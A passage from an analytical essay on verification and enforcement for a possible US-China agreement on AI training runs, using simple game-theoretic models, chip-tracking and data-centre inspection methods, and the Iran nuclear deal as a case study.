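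Human control ranks fourth, although Bessent says the leaders have already agreed on it. A rule limited to nuclear weapons would rank near the top, since neither government has much to gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war. But under a rule for all major operations, the side that waits for human approval may lose a battle between fast autonomous weapons, and its enemy could not be sure beforehand that it would wait. Such a promise may still be worth making, but neither side could safely plan its defences around it.

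Limits on development would reduce the danger the most, if both sides kept them. They come last because a state that cheated successfully might gain a lead that no retaliation could reverse, and the two sides do not trust each other enough to accept that risk.

### What narrow agreements leave untouched

The test ban is also the best evidence against starting small. It moved nuclear testing underground, and a narrow AI rule could similarly move AI development into activities it doesn't cover. Daley notes that some models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer questions, without a new training run. A developer that had to declare large training runs could use its chips for that instead, or split the training among several companies and countries.

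Narrow agreements may also create false assurance. A president who secures a hotline at a summit might feel less pressure to address harder problems, just as pressure to ban underground nuclear tests eased once the fallout had gone. The hotline would do nothing about the most serious dangers until something had gone wrong. A military laboratory that secretly trained a dangerous model would have no incident to report while the model caused no problems, and might be too embarrassed to report one later.

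The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on an alert.

Defenders of modest agreements reply that governments need practice in dealing with each other before an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this case for regular talks. In the German Marshall Fund piece, Dylan Welch expected little from the September summit but also wanted the two countries to build channels they would need as the risks became harder to ignore.

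History gives this reply some support. The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when the superpowers used it to explain their intentions. Technical work can also progress faster than politics. Daley describes the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later wrote into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. He concedes that AI diplomacy cannot wait that long, and suggests short rounds of joint or parallel testing that the two sides could revise as the technology changes.

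The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. At their AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the new dialogue should avoid this mismatch. After Geneva, the two governments went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. Their defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

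Modest agreements can also provide evidence of whether a partner is honest, but only if keeping them is sometimes unpleasant. Suppose half of all governments in China's or America's position would deal honestly with an AI agreement. If 95 per cent of honest governments and 90 per cent of dishonest ones send routine alerts, receiving one raises the chance that the sender is honest from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. If 80 per cent of honest governments and 30 per cent of dishonest ones would report a humiliating failure in their own military laboratory, receiving such a report raises the chance from 50 to 73 per cent. Even this is imperfect evidence that a government would keep to a training cap, since it may be candid about accidents and still cheat when it could win a lasting lead.

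At least one of the two governments does not want small steps to lead to larger ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An American official who holds that view can support the incident channel because it commits the United States to little.

Incident alerts and shared tests are still worth having, because they require little of either government and could help even if no further agreement followed. The case for agreeing only to these depends on how soon a decisive lead in AI could come. If it is decades away, the two governments have time to build trust gradually. If it may be only a few years away, they have reason to negotiate declarations of large training runs now, alongside the alerts, and to find out how much each would have to reveal for the other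 to believe it.

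## How much verification low trust requires

Governments verify an agreement by collecting and judging evidence of whether each party is complying. In the repeated game described earlier, a state always discovers its rival's cheating within a year. Real monitors will sometimes miss it, so negotiators need to know how often monitors must catch cheating to make it no longer worthwhile.

### The detection probability that deters cheating

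Let q be the detection probability, here the chance that monitors discover a violation in the year it takes place. A state that cheats receives T that year. If monitors catch it, the agreement collapses and the state receives P every year afterwards. If they miss it, the agreement survives and the state can go back to complying and receiving R. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δ(qP + (1−q)R)/(1−δ).

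Rearranging gives the lowest detection probability that deters cheating:

q ≥ (1−δ)(T−R)/(δ(R−P)).

With R at 3, P at 1 and δ at 0.9, a cheater loses 2 in every later year if the agreement collapses, a loss worth 18 today. If cheating yields 5, the immediate gain is 2, and an 11 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If cheating yields 20, the gain is 17 and the chance must reach 94 per cent. If cheating yields more than 21, the gain exceeds 18 and no inspection is enough, because the state would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

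An impatient government needs closer monitoring. If δ is 0.6, the later loss is worth only 3 today, and the detection probability needed when cheating earns 5 rises from 11 to 67 per cent. Modest promises need much less monitoring. In the earlier example of incident alerts, a government that hid an incident gained 0.1 and lost 0.5 in every later year. At a δ of 0.9, a detection probability of about 2 per cent would deter it from hiding incidents.

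### Catching a violation in time

In the formula, the cheater keeps T even when monitors catch it. That fits a secret training run that monitors discover only after it has finished. As Daley points out, such a discovery gives the other side information but no warning. If monitors find the run early enough for the other government to get it stopped, the cheater loses T as well as the agreement, so a lower detection probability is enough to deter cheating. The table uses the same values of δ, R and P as before.

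| What cheating earns (T) | Detection probability needed if discovery comes after the run | Detection probability needed if discovery comes in time to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 11% | 10% |
| 20 | 94% | 49% |
| 30 | No probability is enough | 60% |
| 100 | No probability is enough | 84% |

When a state could gain a lot by cheating, an agreement can work only if violations are discovered early, though timing hardly matters for small gains. Arms control specialists call a violation "breakout" if it gains a decisive advantage before the other side can respond. Early discovery would give the other side time to start its own training run, even if the cheater refused to stop.

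Developers can shorten the time monitors have to detect a secret training run by using more chips. If monitors have a 30 per cent chance of noticing the run in any month, they have a 66 per cent chance of catching a three-month run before it ends. If the developer uses three times as many chips and finishes in one month, that chance falls to 30 per cent, unless the larger site is easier to notice.

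A cheater will also pick the method that monitors are least likely to discover. Suppose monitors would catch 90 per cent of undeclared runs in known data centres but only 20 per cent in secret ones. The cheater will build a secret data centre, so q is 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification scheme by its weakest part, although they note that a state might also combine several violations that are each too small to notice.

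### Why more inspection can weaken an agreement

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can also expose the other's weaknesses. This problem affects some weapons more than others. According to Daley, it is worst when a government can't check compliance from outside and inspectors must enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

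Iraq had good reason to worry that weapons inspections would be used to spy on it. UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons between 1991 and 1998. In December 1998, just after they left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and their targets included security services that the inspectors had been investigating. In January 1999, American officials said that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams.

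In the repeated game, leaks can undo the benefit of inspection. Suppose that inspections expose secrets and so reduce each state's payoff by a net 1 a year. Complying is then worth 2 a year instead of 3, so a cheater has less to lose if the agreement collapses, and the detection probability needed when T is 5 doubles from 11 to 22 per cent. Stricter inspections that caught 20 per cent of violations but leaked this much would not deter cheating, even though lighter ones that caught 15 per cent and leaked nothing would.

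Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe compare technologies in two respects. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a harmless one, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry, which determines how much else they will see. Large-scale AI is difficult to verify in both respects. A forbidden training run uses the same kind of chips as a lawful one, and the building that houses the chips may also serve paying customers and military programmes.

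Daley argues that these problems reinforce each other. A government that fears what monitors might learn will restrict their data, which leaves them less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival state then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the original fear. AI speeds up this cycle, so better monitoring technology can make agreement harder to reach. Software that can spot a forbidden run in power records and satellite images can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them, and a government must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data that monitors collect today.

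This is a prediction, and the INF Treaty's 13 years of inspections are a partial counterexample, although a missile is much easier to recognise than a training run. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should pass on only the answer to the compliance question, and that the inspected side should be able to check what data leaves the building. He concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible for AI data centres when the adversary is a state.

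### A worked example: declaring large training runs

Under Daley's proposed bargain, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and monitors would have to check those declarations. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's SB 53, about 32,000 H100 chips could reach it in 90 days, drawing roughly as much power as 25,000 American homes. Laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre owners would have to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly controlled technical office would compare the records with lists of chips and other evidence, and ask for access when they did not match.

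| Method | Violations found | Violations missed | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip inventory | Declared chips that disappear | Runs on chips that nobody declared | Size and location of computing capacity | Now, if inspectors can visit |
| Data-centre inspection | Hidden rooms, moved chips, altered wiring | Forbidden work on declared chips | Layout and bottlenecks | Now |
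| Records from chips or network cables | Undeclared work on known chips | Runs at unknown sites | Work schedules, possibly more | Perhaps months for the simplest cable devices, years for new chips |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of declared work | Runs at unknown sites | Models and training methods, if security fails | Several years |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Any violation that enough people know about | Work by small, loyal teams | Whatever informants know | Now, with unknown reliability |

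### Counting chips and visiting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Each government would declare its AI chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed unnoticed. The inspectors could start at once if both governments let them in.

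New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the printing machines needed to produce them. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared building. China also makes some AI chips domestically, so it would have to admit monitors to its factories.

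Older chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The large data centres Epoch AI had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total, and the secret run in this example would need 0.16 per cent.

Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing such methods on exported American chips first. It rates live video tours of data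 centres as already relatively established.

A rival could use an inventory to target its missiles, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Inspectors can count the chips, check the wiring and, if they see the building during construction, rule out hidden rooms, but they need records to find out whether 32,000 chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

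### Records of what the chips did

One option is to build record-keeping into the chips. H100s already count the operations they perform, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner might be able to falsify the counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that the new chips would take four more years to become common enough. If work began today, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034.

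Distrust makes this option harder still, because Washington would have to trust meters in Huawei's chips and Beijing would have to trust meters in Nvidia's. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security chip in 2020.

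Monitors could instead attach separate devices to the network cables. These devices can use older, simpler chips that both countries can make or inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some of them within several months, but say the difficulty and cost of doing this on a large scale are still unknown.

A recorder can keep a digital fingerprint of the data that pass through it instead of the data themselves. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. Any change to the data would change the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. A developer can therefore keep its data private and later prove that it has not altered them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips without a processor that both sides trust.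 *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has the same aim. These recorders cannot help with undeclared chips.

A simpler device would restrict traffic instead of recording it. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, whereas a chatbot mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Each group could answer customers' questions but would be little use for a large training run. Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code, so enforcement would expose few secrets. But the owner could no longer switch those chips to training.

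Power readings are easy to collect, but they cannot on their own distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from such readings with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise the training, but that no one has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. If software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 lawful jobs, monitors would have to investigate 50 false alarms, any of which could lead to an accusation.

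### Re-running samples

A fingerprint shows that a developer has not changed its data since monitors recorded the fingerprint, but not that the developer described its work truthfully. Monitors can check the description by repeating some of the work. During training, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and gives monitors a fingerprint of each saved version. The monitors later choose some intervals at random. For each one, they load the version saved at the start, run the declared program on the declared data, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved version.

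Monitors can detect extensive misreporting by checking a small sample of a developer's computation. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and misdescribes 5 per cent of them. Monitors who re-ran 60 segments chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false description, using 0.6 per cent of the original computation. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would be 45 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might forge results it never computed, so monitors would also need to test for forgeries.

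Monitors can also use these checks to account for a data centre's whole capacity. If they can confirm what the chips were doing nearly all the time, too little time remains for a secret run. Two million H100s, for example, could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. If monitors confirmed how 95 per cent of that capacity was used, the rest would still be three times the threshold, and a developer that could combine spare time at many sites could hide a run in it. Monitors would have to confirm more than 98 per cent to keep the remainder below the threshold.

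*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets similarly strict standards for verification at data centres that are allowed to run models but not train them. A method would meet these standards if it accounted for more than 95 per cent of computation or wiped the chips' memory every few minutes. The author knew of no prototype that did either.

Re-running also requires a place that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two governments would build and guard together, where neither could see the other's data. Lawfare describes the principle as one party running an agreed program on its private data while the other sees only the result and proof that the right program and data were used. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that something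 happened without revealing a model's parameters or data.

That is true of small tasks. The Oxford initiative says H100s can already do this for low-sensitivity work, but the most sensitive work would need serious investment in security. A building that held the training secrets of every leading American and Chinese AI lab would be one of the most attractive spying targets in the world.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

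Monitors can use chip records to detect a secret run only on chips they already know about, but people involved in a run on other chips can reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding the people who built or maintained the data centres. They suggest that monitors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government can't easily stop a whistleblower from reaching the monitors.

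If 300 people each had a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing a secret run, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one would do so. With 30 people, the chance would be 14 per cent. Fewer people will be in a position to know as AI systems take over more of the work. A police state can also make each person far less likely to talk, as the long secrecy of the Soviet germ-weapons programme suggests.

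Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its permission, and inspectors have often depended on outside tips. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that international inspectors then found violations. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to prove it without endangering the spy.

### What large sites show and small ones hide

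Dodge and Hochberg argue that nobody can inspect AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design "with no inspectable change in inventory". They are right about treaties on how people use models, which inspectors could hardly check. An agreement to declare training runs should be easier to check, because training a frontier model takes a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity.

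Leaks in export controls show how hard it is to police a country without its consent. American officials enforcing those controls have no right to enter a data centre in China, count the chips and install a camera. A treaty could give inspectors that right.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 32,000-chip training run would use about 32 megawatts, but a developer could keep each site under 10 megawatts by spreading the run over four sites of about 8 megawatts each. It could also run 8,000 chips for a year, although that would give monitors and informants more time to discover the project.

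More efficient methods will make training runs easier to hide. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Some 3,600 H100s could then train it in 90 days, in a building that used less than 4 megawatts. The run would also fall below the treaty's threshold, so the developer would not have to declare it. The threshold would also miss abilities that come from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

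Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models need less computation, the first ability monitors will lose is finding hidden sites. They expect monitors could still watch known chips and track new ones from the factory. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for those already in circulation. Each month of delay makes that search harder because more untracked chips enter circulation. Baker and colleagues accept that no compute limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest AI abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

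### How ready the methods are

In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking, three technical and three relying on people. Scher and Thiergart expected most methods to need years of research, but argued that inspectors with generous access could often make up for missing technology. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers also found that the methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

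This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the field is small. Miles Brundage helped write both the Harack and Baker reports, and Scher co-wrote the Harack report as well as his own. The reports' estimates are expert judgements about equipment that mostly does not exist yet and that no hostile intelligence service has had the chance to attack.

Ansari is more pessimistic about timing. The devices a treaty would need most are the least developed, and they may not be widespread before chipmaking spreads to more companies and countries and becomes harder to control.

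An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore depend on inspectors, cameras, satellites, informants and perhaps some simple network devices. Negotiators can calculate the detection probability they need, but nobody has measured how likely this combination is to detect a violation. These tools may well be enough for an agreement to declare training runs, since a government that hides a run gains only surprise. They would be a weak basis for a strict cap if breaking it could bring a lasting lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt to the most dangerous AI development, led by the United States and China and verified by heavier measures. Their plan would move AI chips into monitored facilities and switch off any whose use monitors could not verify.

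### Who decides what is adequate

The 1963 dispute over the number of inspections illustrates a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Experts can say what instruments will detect and how often they will raise false alarms, but political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In the United States those leaders include senators, who may find it convenient to call a treaty unverifiable when they oppose it for other reasons.

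The American negotiator Paul Nitze told senators that verification of the INF Treaty was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Monitors could miss small violations and still meet this standard. Negotiators of an AI training agreement could express the standard in numbers, such as a 60 per cent chance of finding an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ operations within 45 days.

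Numbers would make it possible to test a claim that monitoring is inadequate, though they would not end the argument. Daley suggests that specialists whom both sides trust should test ways to evade the monitoring system in advance. They would disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them, and publish the conclusions without the methods. A senator who objected that a developer could split a training run among four sites would then have to address an estimate of how often monitors would catch it.

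Companies will also influence the decision, because inspectors would enter their buildings. Both governments might accept a level of access that OpenAI or DeepSeek considered ruinous.

### Whether a worse record should mean more inspection

A state's record matters only as evidence about the terms in the detection formula, which has no term for the record itself. Even a government with a terrible history will comply if monitors are likely enough to catch it and it has enough to lose. But if past breaches suggest that its δ is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the detection probability needed when cheating earns 5 rises from 11 to 25 per cent.

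A state's record affects how much evidence it takes to reassure the other side. Suppose Washington will accept a 5 per cent risk that Beijing is hiding a training run. If Washington initially puts the risk at 10 per cent, a search that finds nothing will satisfy it if the search had at least a 53 per cent chance of finding a hidden run. If it starts at 50 per cent, the search needs a 95 per cent chance. Beijing could make the same calculation about Washington.

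Low trust seems to favour stricter routine inspection of the state with the worse record, and weaker states have had to accept that. The UN imposed inspections on Iraq after a war, and Iran accepted unusually close monitoring in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. Neither the United States nor China would agree to a treaty that named it as the less trustworthy party, and the two would never agree on which of them that was. More routine inspection would also expose more secrets, whether or not anyone was cheating.

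The START treaties offer some evidence that governments adjust inspections to how much they trust each other. START I allowed round-the-clock monitoring at certain missile factories, but New START did not. Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust may explain the change. The reduction in monitoring applied equally to both countries.

Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that one side finds suspicious, are a better way to take a bad record into account. Suppose a government will demand a visit when it thinks the chance of a hidden training run is at least 50 per cent, and it receives a satellite image that is six times as likely if there is a hidden run as if there isn't. If it had put the chance at 10 per cent before seeing the image, it now puts it at 40 per cent and waits. If it had started at 20 per cent because of the other side's record, it now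 reaches 60 per cent and demands a visit. The treaty can therefore use identical wording for both countries, and the less trusted one will still face challenges on weaker evidence.

Governments can be reluctant to use a right to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a visit that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving each side a fixed number of visits a year, say six, without having to give a reason. The limit would restrict spying, and since unused visits would expire, asking for one would not amount to an accusation. A government would use all six if it did not trust its partner, but might use only two if it did.

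## Provisions that make an agreement self-enforcing

Better inspections won't deter a government that expects to lose little if inspectors catch it. Treaty drafters can add provisions that increase the loss or reduce the gain from cheating.

Suppose a government has a discount factor, δ, of 0.8 and would lose 2 a year if an agreement collapsed. Next year's loss is worth 1.6 today, the following year's is worth 1.28, and all future losses together are worth 8. If the other side always discovers a violation within the year and responds, this government will comply unless it would gain more than 8 by cheating.

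### Splitting a large concession into steps

Suppose an agreement requires the United States and China to move all their AI chips into monitored buildings on the same day. Suppose also that a government would gain more by keeping its chips while its rival gave up everything than by complying. It would then cheat, and a rival that foresaw this would not sign.

Now suppose the two sides move their chips in three equal steps, and inspectors check each step before the next begins. A government that cheats at any one step gains about 5.7 and still loses 8, so both comply each time. By the third step, inspectors are guarding two-thirds of each side's chips, so neither can gain the full 17 by cheating.

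Dividing an agreement into steps works only if the later steps stay valuable. If a technical advance cut the agreement's value to 1 a year by the third step, future cooperation would be worth only 4, and the government would cheat to gain 5.7. Because the third step is the last, the finished agreement must itself be worth keeping. The gain from cheating must also be spread fairly evenly across the steps. If a third of a country's chips were enough to train a model that gave it a decisive lead, its government could comply with the first two steps and still gain nearly everything by cheating on the third.

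Governments have sometimes taken reciprocal steps without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Both countries withdrew thousands of warheads, but they arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its cuts.

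### Making the loss larger or more certain

The table shows how some other provisions and problems would affect the same agreement.

| Change | Largest gain from cheating that the agreement can withstand |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8 |
| The victim responds to only half of violations | 4 |
| A breach also ends tariff relief worth 1 a year | 12 |
| A breach also forfeits a deposit worth 5 | 13 |
| False alarms end the agreement in one year out of ten | 5.1 |

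A government that discovers a violation may choose not to respond if a summit or a trade deal matters more to it at the time. Automatic suspension removes that choice. For example, the treaty could lift a cap for both sides as soon as one of them refused to admit inspectors within 24 hours. A refusal is a better trigger than a finding of guilt because both sides can see that it has happened.

A false alarm could trigger an automatic suspension. If mistakes ended the agreement in one year out of ten, it could no longer protect even the steps of 5.7 in the staging example. A suspension should therefore be easy to reverse, for example by ending when the inspectors gain access.

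Drafters can also agree penalties in advance. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty can enforce itself only through punishments that the other parties would want to carry out. Ordinary retaliation often fails this test because it hurts both sides. In the basic repeated game, where compliance earns 3 and cheating earns 5, a single year of mutual cheating is never enough to deter a breach. A treaty could instead require the cheater to comply for a year while its victim exceeds the cap. The victim would earn 5 instead of 3, so it would want to carry out the punishment. The cheater would earn nothing that year, which is enough to deter any government with a δ of at least 0.67. An AI agreement could give the victim the right to one training run as large as the illegal one. This would restore the balance between the two countries but produce a second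 potentially dangerous model.

Under issue linkage, a state that breaks an agreement also loses something in another field. Mattes found that this was more common in alliances with an unreliable member. The other side must still be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett's main example of a credible threat is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Members had reason to enforce the restrictions because production might otherwise have moved to those countries. A threat to end tariff relief over an AI violation would be less credible, because the country that ended it would also pay higher prices.

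A deposit lets the victim of a broken commitment collect compensation without having to take action that hurts its own interests. The United States and Iran set one up in January 1981, when Iran released its American hostages and the United States unfroze Iranian money. A bank in the Netherlands held $1 billion of that money to pay American companies and citizens who won claims against Iran at a new tribunal. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Americans collected more than $2 billion, although Iran eventually stopped topping up the account in full.

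The bank could pay because a tribunal that both governments had helped to appoint decided the claims. An AI deposit would need a similar body to decide when a state had forfeited it. The deposit would also have to be very large, worth at least 9 in the example with a gain of 17.

### Notice, review dates and escape clauses

Most modern treaties let a member leave. Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that an exit clause makes governments more willing to sign, since they can get out if the agreement turns out badly, but also lets them leave when compliance becomes inconvenient.

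A notice period reduces what a state gains by leaving. In the basic game, a state that secretly breaks a cap earns 5 in the first year because its rival is still complying. A state that gives a year's notice must comply during that year, after which both states may exceed the cap. It then earns 1 in its first year outside the agreement, 2 less than it earned by complying. It will leave only if it no longer values the agreement, or if it can use the notice period to prepare faster than its rival.

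Leaving out the exit clause would not stop a determined government from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty without such a clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then it must give 12 months' notice (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). Governments have ignored these rules. The United States, for example, withdrew from a protocol on consular disputes without a notice period.

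Review dates make an agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that governments that care about the future are more likely to keep a deal but also bargain harder over its terms, since they will have to live with them for longer. Suppose a favourable clause is worth 1 a year to a government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8, and the government loses 2 for each year without an agreement. A permanent clause is worth 5, so a year of deadlock is worth enduring to get it. If the parties will renegotiate after two years, the clause is worth only 1.8, so the government should give way and sign.

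A review date is safer than an expiry date because the existing terms stay in force if the review fails. New START had an expiry date, and its terms lapsed when that date passed. AI agreements would need frequent reviews anyway, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

An escape clause lets a state temporarily break a rule, accept a penalty, and then return to compliance. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner showed in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that such clauses help governments that can't predict the domestic pressure they will face. The penalty must be high enough to prevent routine use but low enough that a government under severe domestic pressure accepts it rather than leaving the agreement.

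Suppose a government normally earns 5 in a year when it exceeds a cap, but an emergency raises that to 12. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, complying for good is worth 15 and breaking the agreement is worth 16, so the government breaks it. Paying its partner 4 to exceed the cap for one year and then returning to compliance would be worth 20, if the agreement allowed it. In a normal year, the government would gain only 2 by exceeding the cap, so it would not pay 4 to do so. Any payment between 2 and 8 would have the same effect, and a payment of at least 3 would also fully compensate the partner.

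An AI agreement could use such a clause for small excesses, such as extra training to help stop an epidemic. It could not safely allow a training run that might give one state a permanent lead, because that state might never need to return to compliance.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined several of these devices and had unusually strict inspections. But its penalties threatened only Iran, and the United States withdrew in 2018.

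Iran made its nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union in July 2015. It agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

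Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could visit the enrichment plants every day. They also monitored uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, so that Iran could not easily supply a secret plant. If they suspected an undeclared site, Iran could delay their access for at most 24 days.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the two sides exchanged concessions in steps. Iran first shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and dismantled centrifuges. The United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their main nuclear sanctions only after the IAEA confirmed this in January 2016.

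If Iran breached the deal, a procedure known as the snapback could restore the old UN sanctions. Any other government in the deal could tell the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single Western veto was enough to bring the sanctions back, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran as they normally could.

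The deal contained no comparable penalty for the United States. President Obama had not submitted it to the Senate, and it did not require notice before withdrawal. President Trump announced the American exit in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The restored American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, and Iranian oil exports fell by more than half. Boeing lost orders worth about $20 billion at list prices, but the American government forfeited nothing under the deal.

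Supporters of the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal thought the deal was worth little to the United States, since it did not cover Iran's missiles and its main limits would expire. A government that takes this view will leave unless it would lose something substantial by leaving. The negotiators might have arranged such a loss, for example by having Russia hold Iran's uranium as a deposit and return it to Iran if American sanctions came back.

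Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried, with little success, to preserve some trade. From May 2019 it abandoned the limits one by one. It enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021, then cut back inspections, and enriched to 60 per cent that April. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

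The snapback failed to stop any of this. A threat to withdraw sanctions relief works only while there is relief to withdraw, and the United States had already withdrawn most of it. The Europeans also hesitated because the penalty was all or nothing, and Iran threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they used it. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, most because the United States had left the deal.

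In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback that August, less than two months before their right to do so expired, and the UN sanctions formally returned on 28 September. Russia and China called the move invalid. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the UN committee overseeing the sanctions was paralysed a year later. The drafters had stopped Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions but could not make either country enforce them.

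Inspectors have not returned to Iran's main nuclear sites since the 2025 attack, and some facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not continue while the American president was threatening further attacks, as Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports.

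The nuclear deal restrained Iran while both sides kept it. Its failure is strong evidence against relying on one-sided penalties, but weaker evidence against agreements with hostile states in general.

### The enforcement terms of a draft AI agreement

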